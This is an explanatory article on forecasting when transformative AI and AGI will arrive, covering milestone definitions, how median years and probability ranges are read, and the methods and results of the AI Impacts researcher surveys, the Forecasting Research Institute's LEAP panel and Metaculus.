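# Forecasting when transformative AI arrives: median estimates for the 2030s, and why exponential progress is hard to intuit

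## What is being forecast and how to read a median year

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) progress are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Academics survey AI researchers, forecasting organizations ask panels or the users of a website, and a few individuals build mathematical models or publish their own judgment. The public usually sees a single year, which is nearly always a median, meaning that the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is one point in the full forecast, which people in the field call a timeline.

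Two forecasters can name years decades apart without disagreeing, because they may have different events in mind. Even when they name the same year, they may disagree about nearly everything else.

### The milestones

The broadest of these events is transformative AI, a term from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that sets off a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test with three ways to pass. AI would pass if it could do all the work of human scientists on some other technology that goes on to transform the world. It would also pass if it could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs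 or more than half of the world's wages. Finally, it would pass if it were itself the transforming technology, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change transformative AI would be. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, attributed this to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much milder change. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they changed far more after the original industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars.

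Some forecasters want a threshold they can check against statistics. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and panels, reports answers to a question that used such a threshold. AI counted as transformative if world output in some year exceeded 115% of the highest output of any earlier full year. Using the highest earlier year as the baseline excludes rebounds from a slump. The threshold is demanding compared with recent growth of about 3% a year. In exponential growth, a quantity grows by a constant factor in each equal period, as money does at compound interest. At 3% a year, world output has a doubling time of about 23 years; at 15%, it would double in five.

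Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people across nearly all cognitive work. People roughly agree on that, but their precise definitions differ. The company OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, this is loose enough that one commentator thought a model already on sale had met it, while the newsletter's editor, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and others disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is much stricter. It requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. The forecasting website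 Metaculus uses a four-part definition that includes skill with robots. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes this definition as too strict because it includes robotics, and too lax because a system could meet it without being able to complete a long project.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the milestone in the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and added, "Think feasibility, not adoption." Every task includes physical work such as wiring a house, so HLMI is a stricter standard than AGI. It is also stricter than transformative AI, because machines could be transformative while only complementing human workers. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick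 Bostrom used the same name for a weaker standard, AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

The narrowest milestone here is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it at roughly the point where an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. An AI could meet this definition without being good at law, medicine or plumbing.

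The choice of what to forecast can change the probability. In a single survey cited by Hadshar, superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments) put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13% and the chance of the 15% jump in output by then at 3.8%. Differing definitions also make individual forecasters harder to compare. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared prominent forecasters under one definition of AGI, but its author conceded that the definition fit some of their forecasts only loosely.

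### In what order, and how far apart

Forecasters who expect fast change usually expect it to start inside AI companies. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the first milestone is an automated coder that can replace a company's programmers. The next is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which also has the judgment to choose research directions and learn from experiments. The third is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), a demanding form of AGI that is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans.

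The time between steps in this sequence depends on a feedback loop. An AI that does AI research can help build a better AI researcher, and if the loop is strong, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. The loop weakens as good ideas get harder to find, and a company's limited computing power restricts how many it can test. In some of the project's simulations, going from SAR to superintelligence took months, while in others the acceleration faded and further progress depended on getting more computing power.

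Small changes in wording change the forecast date, even within AI research. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three thresholds. AIs reach adequacy when they could make at least some progress without humans, parity when removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the humans would, and supremacy when removing the humans would speed the work up. Parity is close to the SAR. Cotra guesses that adequacy will come within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within one more year. Cotra also warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can double or triple the median forecast. After crossing these thresholds in AI research, AIs still have to cross them in the physical industries that make chips, power plants and robots.

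There may be a longer gap between when AI gains a capability and when that capability changes society. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

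AI already shows some evidence of such a lag. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a benchmark of realistic job tasks on which models soon reached the level of industry experts, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. This may be partly because the benchmark missed much of what the jobs involve. Another reason is that capability has to be followed by products, early adoption and a slower restructuring of work, as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* describes. But electrification may be a poor guide to the length of the delay, because factories had to install motors, whereas software spreads over existing networks. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

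So transformative AI may come well after AGI, or before it. Karnofsky wanted the term to cover systems that lack many human abilities. His example was an AI that speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did by reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds other events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines, including a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point could pass before any economic statistic changes.

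### A timeline is a spread of probability

Once the milestone is defined, a forecaster estimates the probability that it will arrive by each year. Forecasters often summarize these probabilities with the years by which they think the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.

Forecasters who share a median year can appear to agree in a headline even when their ranges are very different. In an invented example, Ines and Tom forecast the same milestone in 2026, and both give a median of 2035. Ines's 10–90% range is 2029 to 2045, while Tom's is 2028 to 2150.

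Three points do not determine a whole curve, so estimating the chance for any other year requires a rule for filling in the rest. Grace and colleagues fitted a standard curve, the gamma distribution, to each respondent's three answers. For Ines and Tom, a simple rule is to treat the wait from 2026 as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with different widths before and after the median. This implies about a 17% chance of arrival by 2030 for Ines and 24% for Tom. Their chances of arrival after 2060 differ much more, at about 1% for Ines and 26% for Tom. Tom's 26% is only a rough estimate, since joining his points with straight lines instead would raise it to 41%. His stated range does limit that chance to between 10% and 50%, and Ines's range limits hers to below 10%.

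Tom has more reason than Ines to prepare both for the milestone arriving in the next four years and for it still not having arrived by 2060. Neither of them is predicting that it will arrive in 2035. Even Ines gives only about a 7% chance to the twelve months that follow the median, and an arrival in 2040 would be well within the range of her forecast.

The median is one of three "typical" years a forecaster might quote. The mode is the single most likely year, and the mean is the average of all possible years, weighted by their probability. Suppose ten equally likely arrival dates stand in for Tom's beliefs: 2028, 2030, 2031, 2031, 2034, 2036, 2045, 2070, 2150 and 2300. The mode is 2031. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth dates, is 2035. The mean is a little past 2075. If the last date were 3000 instead of 2300, the mean would rise by 70 years, but the mode and median would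 not change.

Real timeline forecasts are lopsided because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed almost without limit. Eli Lifland's forecast for the automated coder, published with the AI Futures Model in December 2025, gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 (the median) and a 90% chance by 2085. In a forecast with this shape, the most likely year (the mode) generally falls before the median, and the mean falls after it. Someone who says 2030 is the most likely year may therefore hold the same view as someone who says the median is 2035.

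A group's median year can mean either the median of its members' median years or the year when the average of their probability curves reaches 50%. These two years can differ.

### "Never", and other conditions

Some people think a milestone may never arrive. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks that AI able to sustain itself without people is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never come. If a forecast includes any chance of "never", it has no finite mean, because the average would include an infinite wait. It still has a median year only if that chance is below 50%, and the median moves later. If Ines gives a 20% chance of "never" and keeps her old curve for the other 80%, her new median is the year when the old curve reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That moves her median from 2035 to about 2037. The same 20% moves Tom's median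 about eight years later because his curve has a long tail.

"2035" and "2035, if it happens at all" are different forecasts. The second is conditional, meaning that it holds only if something else is true. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put an 80% chance on AGI before 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, gave 2050 as the median year. The same experts placed the 75% point of that conditional curve at 2065, so without the assumption, the chance of AGI would reach 50% somewhere in the later 2050s. This conversion is rough because it combines medians from separate answers.

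Forecasts also depend on assumptions about what people will do. Grace and colleagues asked for dates assuming that science continues "without major negative disruption". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had been unclear about whether they were forecasting the actual world or one in which no one slows AI down. Their documentation implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. They now forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, which they consider more informative than guessing how much governments will intervene.

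To turn such a forecast into a plain one, a reader has to supply the missing probabilities:

P(by 2030) = P(no slowdown) × P(by 2030, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by 2030, given a slowdown)

If transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and a slowdown is as likely as not, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 40%. The median conditional on no slowdown then falls before 2030 and the unconditional median falls after it, even though both use the same assumptions about the technology.

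### The present spread

As of late 2026, published forecasts range from the near future to the middle of the century. Lifland and colleagues expect the SAR in 2027 if no one deliberately slows development. Many medians for AGI fall in the 2030s, including the Metaculus community's. Two groups give medians near 2050: the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who use a strict definition of AGI, and the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed about HLMI in 2023.

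## How surveys of AI researchers produce a median year

The AI researchers' median for HLMI, 2047, comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts calculated 2047 from several thousand separate guesses about years and probabilities, rather than asking each researcher for a single date and taking the middle one. Some of its choices in the calculation moved the result by a decade or more.

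In an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom used their weaker definition of HLMI. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

### From questionnaire to headline

In the fall of 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone it could find contact details for who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 15% responded, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, and 2,778 people took part. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave each participant a random subset of the questions, so the HLMI date is based on answers from 1,714 people.

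Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived. The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

Suppose that an invented researcher, Nadia, is in the half that gives years. She answers 5, 20 and 60, meaning 2028, 2043 and 2083. To fill in the other years, AI Impacts looks for the gamma distribution that comes closest to her three points. Gamma distributions are a family of lopsided curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. The probability of arrival at time t is proportional to

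t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. Two adjustable numbers cannot usually match three points exactly, so the fit is a compromise. If "closest" means the smallest total squared error in the probabilities, the best curve for Nadia has k of about 1.35 and θ of about 20 years. It gives 11%, 49% and 91% where she had said 10%, 50% and 90%. Her median moves later by about half a year, and her 90% point moves from 60 years to about 57. The curve also fills in opinions that she never expressed, such as a 25% chance of HLMI within ten years and a chance of little more than 1% that it takes over a century.

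The fitting does little harm to Nadia's answer, but it matters much more for Omar, another invented respondent, who is in the half that gives probabilities. He puts the chance of HLMI at 5% in 10 years, 10% in 20 years and 20% in 40 years. A gamma curve fitted to those points does not reach 50% until more than a century from now. Omar gave no probability for any date after 2063, so his median depends almost entirely on the kind of curve AI Impacts chose. Gamma curves also climb to 100% eventually, so they cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come.

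Finally, AI Impacts combines the curves by taking the mean of the respondents' probabilities for each future year, giving equal weight to the two forms of the question. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

The group's headline year can differ from the view of a typical researcher. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 5%, 20%, 35%, 95% and 95%. The mean is 50%, so 2047 would be the headline year. Yet three of the five think HLMI will probably not have arrived by then, and the middle researcher gives it only a 35% chance. Low percentages are even harder to interpret. In the 2023 survey, the mean reached 10% in 2027, which could happen if every researcher put the chance of HLMI by then at about 10%, or if a tenth of them were certain of it and the rest gave it no chance.

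The real answers varied widely, although respondents may not have realized how much. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% chose "a lot".

The form of the question shifted the median by about 17 years. The combined curve reached 50% after 17 years, in about 2040, for people who gave years, and after 34 years, in about 2057, for people who gave probabilities. The published 2047 combines the two. The earlier waves showed the same pattern, and Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate. Part of the difference may come from the kind of extrapolation that Omar's answers require, since the answers of anyone who gives HLMI less than an even chance after 40 years do not determine their median.

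### How the date moved between waves

In 2016, with 352 respondents, the HLMI date was 2061. In 2022, with 738, it was 2060. In 2023 it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The early end of the forecast, the 10% point, moved only from 2029 to 2027.

Grace and colleagues found that inviting authors at all six venues in 2023, rather than at two conferences as in 2022, had no notable effect on opinion. The mixture of question forms cannot explain the jump either. Even the people who gave probabilities, whose forecasts tended to be later, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, while the combined forecast in 2022 had put it 37 years away. The larger sample made the estimate of the average opinion more precise, but the researchers' opinions had not converged.

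So researchers' views of HLMI probably did change, and the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys gave them good reason. Oddly, their forecasts for concrete tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 questionnaires shared 32 of these tasks, and the expected dates moved earlier by an average of one year. Twenty-one tasks moved closer and 11 moved further away. Respondents expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so the dates had less room to move. But the expected wait for HLMI had shrunk by about a third, and a cut of that size would have brought many tasks forward by two or three years. Perhaps researchers now saw less distance between tasks like these and HLMI, or perhaps a year of exciting news mainly changed their answers to the questions they had little evidence about.

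AI Impacts ran the latest wave in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median estimate for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Until the new results came out, people kept citing the 2023 wave. Sarma and colleagues were still using its date of 2047 in April 2026.

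### All tasks or all occupations

In the same 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked a different group of 774 respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. As with HLMI, they were to consider what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it. AI Impacts combined their answers in the same way and got 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI.

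Earlier surveys also showed this gap. In 2022, the date for full automation of labor was 2164, more than a century after the date for HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)* reports the median answers from the first wave in 2016: 50 years for a 10% chance of full automation, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance.

The gap runs in the wrong direction. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it might come earlier because some tasks are not part of anyone's job. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents were not necessarily inconsistent. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average.

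The two groups' near-term estimates were fairly close. The group that considered occupations gave a 10% chance by 2037, ten years later than the group that considered tasks. Their dates diverge more at higher probabilities, where the fitting also has the most influence. This is because the last date given to people who estimated probabilities was usually 50 years ahead, and 2116 is 93 years after the survey.

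Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Without that instruction, someone who thought a great war or a collapse of research funding was likely would reasonably give a later date. This may explain some of the 69-year gap, but it could explain most of it only if respondents thought a long and severe disruption to science was very likely.

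The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation of labor, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The people who answered about HLMI did not get these earlier questions. Imagining a robot surgeon brings particular obstacles to mind, while "every task" is easy to think about abstractly. AI Impacts could test this explanation by giving some respondents the occupations question without the questions that precede it.

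Another suggestion is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" and mostly of mental work when they read "task". The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated give this only limited support. The largest category, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work, which is roughly what the respondents do themselves. The sciences followed with 77, healthcare practitioners and technical healthcare workers with 56, and management with 49. If the difficulty of building good robot hands were delaying the date, we would expect builders and plumbers to rank higher.

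Respondents may also have considered adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instruction. An occupation involves employers, licenses and customers, so it is hard to imagine one ending without picturing a slow process. Grace and colleagues thought this was possible after testing the questions on people who explained their thinking aloud.

If any of these explanations is right, the two dates differ mostly because respondents had different things in mind when they answered, and it would be a mistake to treat either date as a settled belief. Few researchers can have had a probability curve for the automation of all work before they saw the questionnaire. They constructed one in a few minutes, based on what the wording suggested. This doesn't mean that the truth lies halfway between the two dates, or that the later one is more realistic. But anyone who quotes 2047 as what AI researchers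 expect leaves out a second answer that the same survey got by asking a slightly different question.

Changes over time are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same between waves. Whatever makes the answers about occupations so late presumably affected them in 2022 too. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, and Grace and colleagues found the drop statistically significant among respondents who gave years. Answers to both questions moved earlier, even though the dates they produce differ.

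### Combining the answers differently

If the two questions describe nearly the same event, it may make sense to pool their answers. Adamczewski (2024) did this in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts. The pooled answers give a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Adamczewski's 20% is surprisingly low, and pooling the questions is not enough to explain it. AI Impacts' own averages put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50%. Even if everyone in the occupations group had put the chance by 2047 at zero, an equal mixture of the two averages would still be 25%. The way individual answers are combined must therefore matter too. A median across respondents can easily be lower than a mean. In the example of the five researchers, the mean was 50% and the median 35%, because two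 people who were nearly certain pulled the mean up.

Neither way of combining answers is simply correct. The mean reflects the sizable minority who expect HLMI soon, which may matter to someone deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival. The median is closer to what people usually understand by "what researchers think", and a few extreme answers cannot move it far. Adamczewski's general point is that fitting a curve to each response and aggregating the curves both require judgment, though headlines rarely mention this.

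If some respondents meant adoption when they answered about occupations, a pooled figure mixes forecasts of two different events. Whoever pools the answers also still has to decide how much weight to give each question. Quoting both the 20% year and the 80% year, which are 55 years apart, has the advantage of showing the uncertainty.

### Who answers

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the median year would be off, and careful curve fitting would not correct it. One reader suggested in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the findings, that many researchers who are not worried about AI may never have opened the survey.

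A response rate of 15% is not unusual for a survey of this kind. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect only about 10%. A similarly large recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. AI Impacts tried to reach people other than enthusiasts by paying respondents $50, sending many reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The most skipped question, at 10%, was about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher.

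These figures show that few people quit the survey partway, but they give little information about those who never began. AI Impacts therefore looked up demographic details of non-respondents, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Women were an exception, responding at about two-thirds of the overall rate, though they made up only around a tenth of those invited. Researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were also less likely to respond, at 84% of the average rate, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. Correcting for their lower response rate would bring the date forward by only about a year, even if half of all the invited researchers had studied in Asia.

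Opinion is harder to check than demographics, because nobody knows what the researchers who didn't respond think. In AI Impacts' most direct test, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of human extinction of 5%, the same as everyone else. That is good evidence that the extinction result did not come from worried researchers responding in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about dates, because the invitation mentioned the future of AI progress, though not risk, and people who expect major advances soon may have been keener to respond.

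One version of this problem has a rough limit. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Suppose all of them were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047. Without them, the group's estimated chance of HLMI by then would fall from 50% to about 44%, which would move the median later but would not transform the forecast. The limit does not cover people who are enthusiastic about AI progress but have no special interest in its social effects. Some researchers also decline to take part on principle. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, two of the 12 who answered said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people are far too few to show how common that is.

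Even if everyone AI Impacts invited had responded, the sample would still be skewed, because people who doubt that AI will amount to much are less likely to make a career of it and so less likely to be invited. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of this kind may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Publishing at a top conference also doesn't make someone good at forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops.

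## What forecasting panels and prediction platforms estimate

Forecasting panels and platforms try to get better estimates than one-time questionnaires by choosing people for their skill or knowledge, asking them to explain their answers, or returning to the same question months later. A researcher who fills in a questionnaire once has little reason to work out a careful probability curve, and nobody may ever score the answer. The panels' and platforms' medians for AGI run from about 2030 to the late 2050s, and much of that range comes from who takes part and what exactly the question asks.

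### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) roughly every month since June 2025, and it plans to continue for three years. The panel began with more than 300 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. Members explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three survey waves.

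Surveying the same people again makes it easier to interpret a change in their forecasts. When the AI researchers' date for HLMI jumped 13 years between surveys, Grace and colleagues had to check that a different mix of respondents had not caused the jump. LEAP can compare its members' answers with the ones they gave earlier. It did so in wave 8 (April 20 to May 11, 2026) by repeating a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040.

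The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The level that superforecasters most often picked as likeliest changed from the decade in 2025 to the century in 2026. The public's answers barely changed. About three-quarters of respondents stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

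Level 9 is close to transformative AI. On average, the experts in wave 8 gave a 24% chance to level 9 and an 11% chance to level 10, or about a 35% chance that AI will have had at least a level 9 effect by 2040.

### From a conditional median to a plain one

Wave 8 also covered AGI, using the institute's strict definition, which compares commercially available systems with top professionals. The standard is how professionals performed in 2025, so it does not rise as AI helps people get better at their jobs. A model that a company keeps for its own use would not count.

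Panelists first gave the probability of AGI before 2100, then the year they expected it, assuming it does arrive by then. Superforecasters and experts both gave a median probability of 80%. The median year was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives a plain forecast:

| By | Chance, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 | Plain chance |
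|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The plain chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' 50% point in 2050 and their 75% point in 2065. Their plain median is therefore 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later than the headline year. If the superforecasters' curve has a similar shape, their plain median would be about 2054.

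The result is only illustrative, because each input is a median over panelists and the two medians may come from different people. Suppose a panel has three members. Ana is almost certain of AGI before 2100 and gives 2035 as her conditional median year. Ben gives 80% and 2070, and Carla gives 40% and 2050. The panel's medians are 80% and 2050, the same as the real experts'. But Ana's unconditional median is about 2035, Ben's is later than 2070, and Carla has none before 2100 because her probability is below 50%. Ben's date is therefore the panel's median, and it is well over a decade later than the conversion suggests. With other combinations of answers, the conversion could give a date that is too late.

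The same rough conversion gives AGI about a 22% chance by 2040, well below the 35% for an impact at level 9 or above. The figures differ partly because the 35% is a mean and the AGI figures are medians. The answers are also consistent if some panelists think AI could transform society before it beats top professionals at every desk job.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

The question was when more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. A member who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2045. One who expects excitement to convince most panelists too early should give a date before they expect AGI to arrive. The institute words questions this way so that it can score forecasts even if people dispute whether an event has happened.

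In 2025, similar wording led to a mistake. The first wave of LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and finish years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked experts what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, but the institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would best match reality.

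But an expected share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through what a careful respondent would have had to do. In a simplified version of the example, someone believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. This person expects about 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and about 20% to choose it otherwise. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so the best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by their probabilities:

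0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

If the institute scored by absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%. Neither figure is the 23% that the respondent actually believes.

Few respondents are likely to have done this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others predicted the vote, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

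The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who works on the panel, defended asking about other people's answers because even a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can accurately predict what the others will say. He also pointed out that each of the report's main findings had other support, and titotal agreed that the problem did not undermine the report as a whole. But a single question can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. A panelist may answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not, or because they expect the other panelists to choose at random. As titotal suggested, the institute could first ask directly for the probability, then add questions about the panel that it can score.

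The AGI question in wave 8 avoids the worst of this. Members estimate the probability that a majority will agree, which either happens or doesn't, so the 80% is a probability. The 80% still depends partly on what members think of one another's judgment. The wording may also bring little benefit for a forecast about 2050, because a three-year panel may not exist by then to give its verdict.

### The Metaculus community

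Anyone can sign up for Metaculus, submit a probability curve for a question about dates, and revise or withdraw it later. The site asks users for their probabilities directly and scores them once the answer is known. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that the site is not a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome. Metaculus combines users' latest curves into a single community curve, leaving out bots by default. The headline date is where that curve reaches 50%, and the range beside it runs from the 25% point to the 75% point, so it looks narrower than the 10–90% ranges that many individual forecasters publish.

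Metaculus has used a formula that gives recent forecasts much more weight than old ones. It numbers users' current forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With forecasts from 1,900 users, the newest 60 or so carry about half the total weight, and the newest 200 carry about 90%. This keeps the estimate up to date, but the median can also move just because different people visited the site that month. LEAP's fixed membership largely avoids this problem.

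The main AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), asks when such a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". To count, a system has to pass a two-hour test in which judges try to expose it as a machine, answer questions from many fields and show skill with robots, among other things. The community's median has moved a long way since the question opened in August 2020:

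| When | Median | 25% and 75% points |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 50 years away | – |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027, April 2043 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026, April 2038 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 2029 (25% point) |
| about summer 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028, October 2036 |

80,000 Hours reported the 2020 and February 2026 figures, and the latest figure comes from Metaculus's published question list. Almost all of the change came before the end of 2024. Since then, the median has moved back and forth within a range of about three years. Between December 2024 and February 2025 it moved 21 months earlier, although the number of forecasters grew only from 1,437 to 1,499. One would expect such a shift when a fairly small number of recent forecasts carry most of the weight in the median.

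A second question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), sets a lower bar. It requires one system that can do a set of things a typical college graduate finds easy. Examples in The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* include solving the math section of the SAT, a college entrance exam, from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In early 2020 the median forecast was 2050. It later moved earlier, to October 2042 and then, within about a year, to January 2026. By October 2025 it had moved back to October 2027, and in about the summer of 2026 it was September 2027, with the question still open. An AI might have all the required skills some time before anyone runs all the tests on a single system, so the date may partly reflect how long people take to check.

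Unlike LEAP's headline figure, these medians are not conditional on AGI arriving this century. Users can put some probability after 2199, and in February 2025 the community put 1.7% there. The fair comparison for Metaculus's median of 2030 is therefore the LEAP experts' unconditional median of 2057 or 2058, about 27 years later. The definitions explain some of the gap, since a system could meet Metaculus's criteria without being able to do most professional jobs.

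The forecasters also differ, and 80,000 Hours points out that Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters considered the same definition of AGI, and their median estimate was a 25% chance by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with much more interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. Superforecasters as a group have also changed their estimates since then, and those on LEAP now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do.

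### Groups that expect AGI sooner

In 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast that year's AI benchmarks and revenues and to say when they expected "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). This milestone is easier than the HLMI in the AI researchers' surveys because it covers only cognitive tasks. The median forecast was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The leaderboard ranked 413 forecasters.

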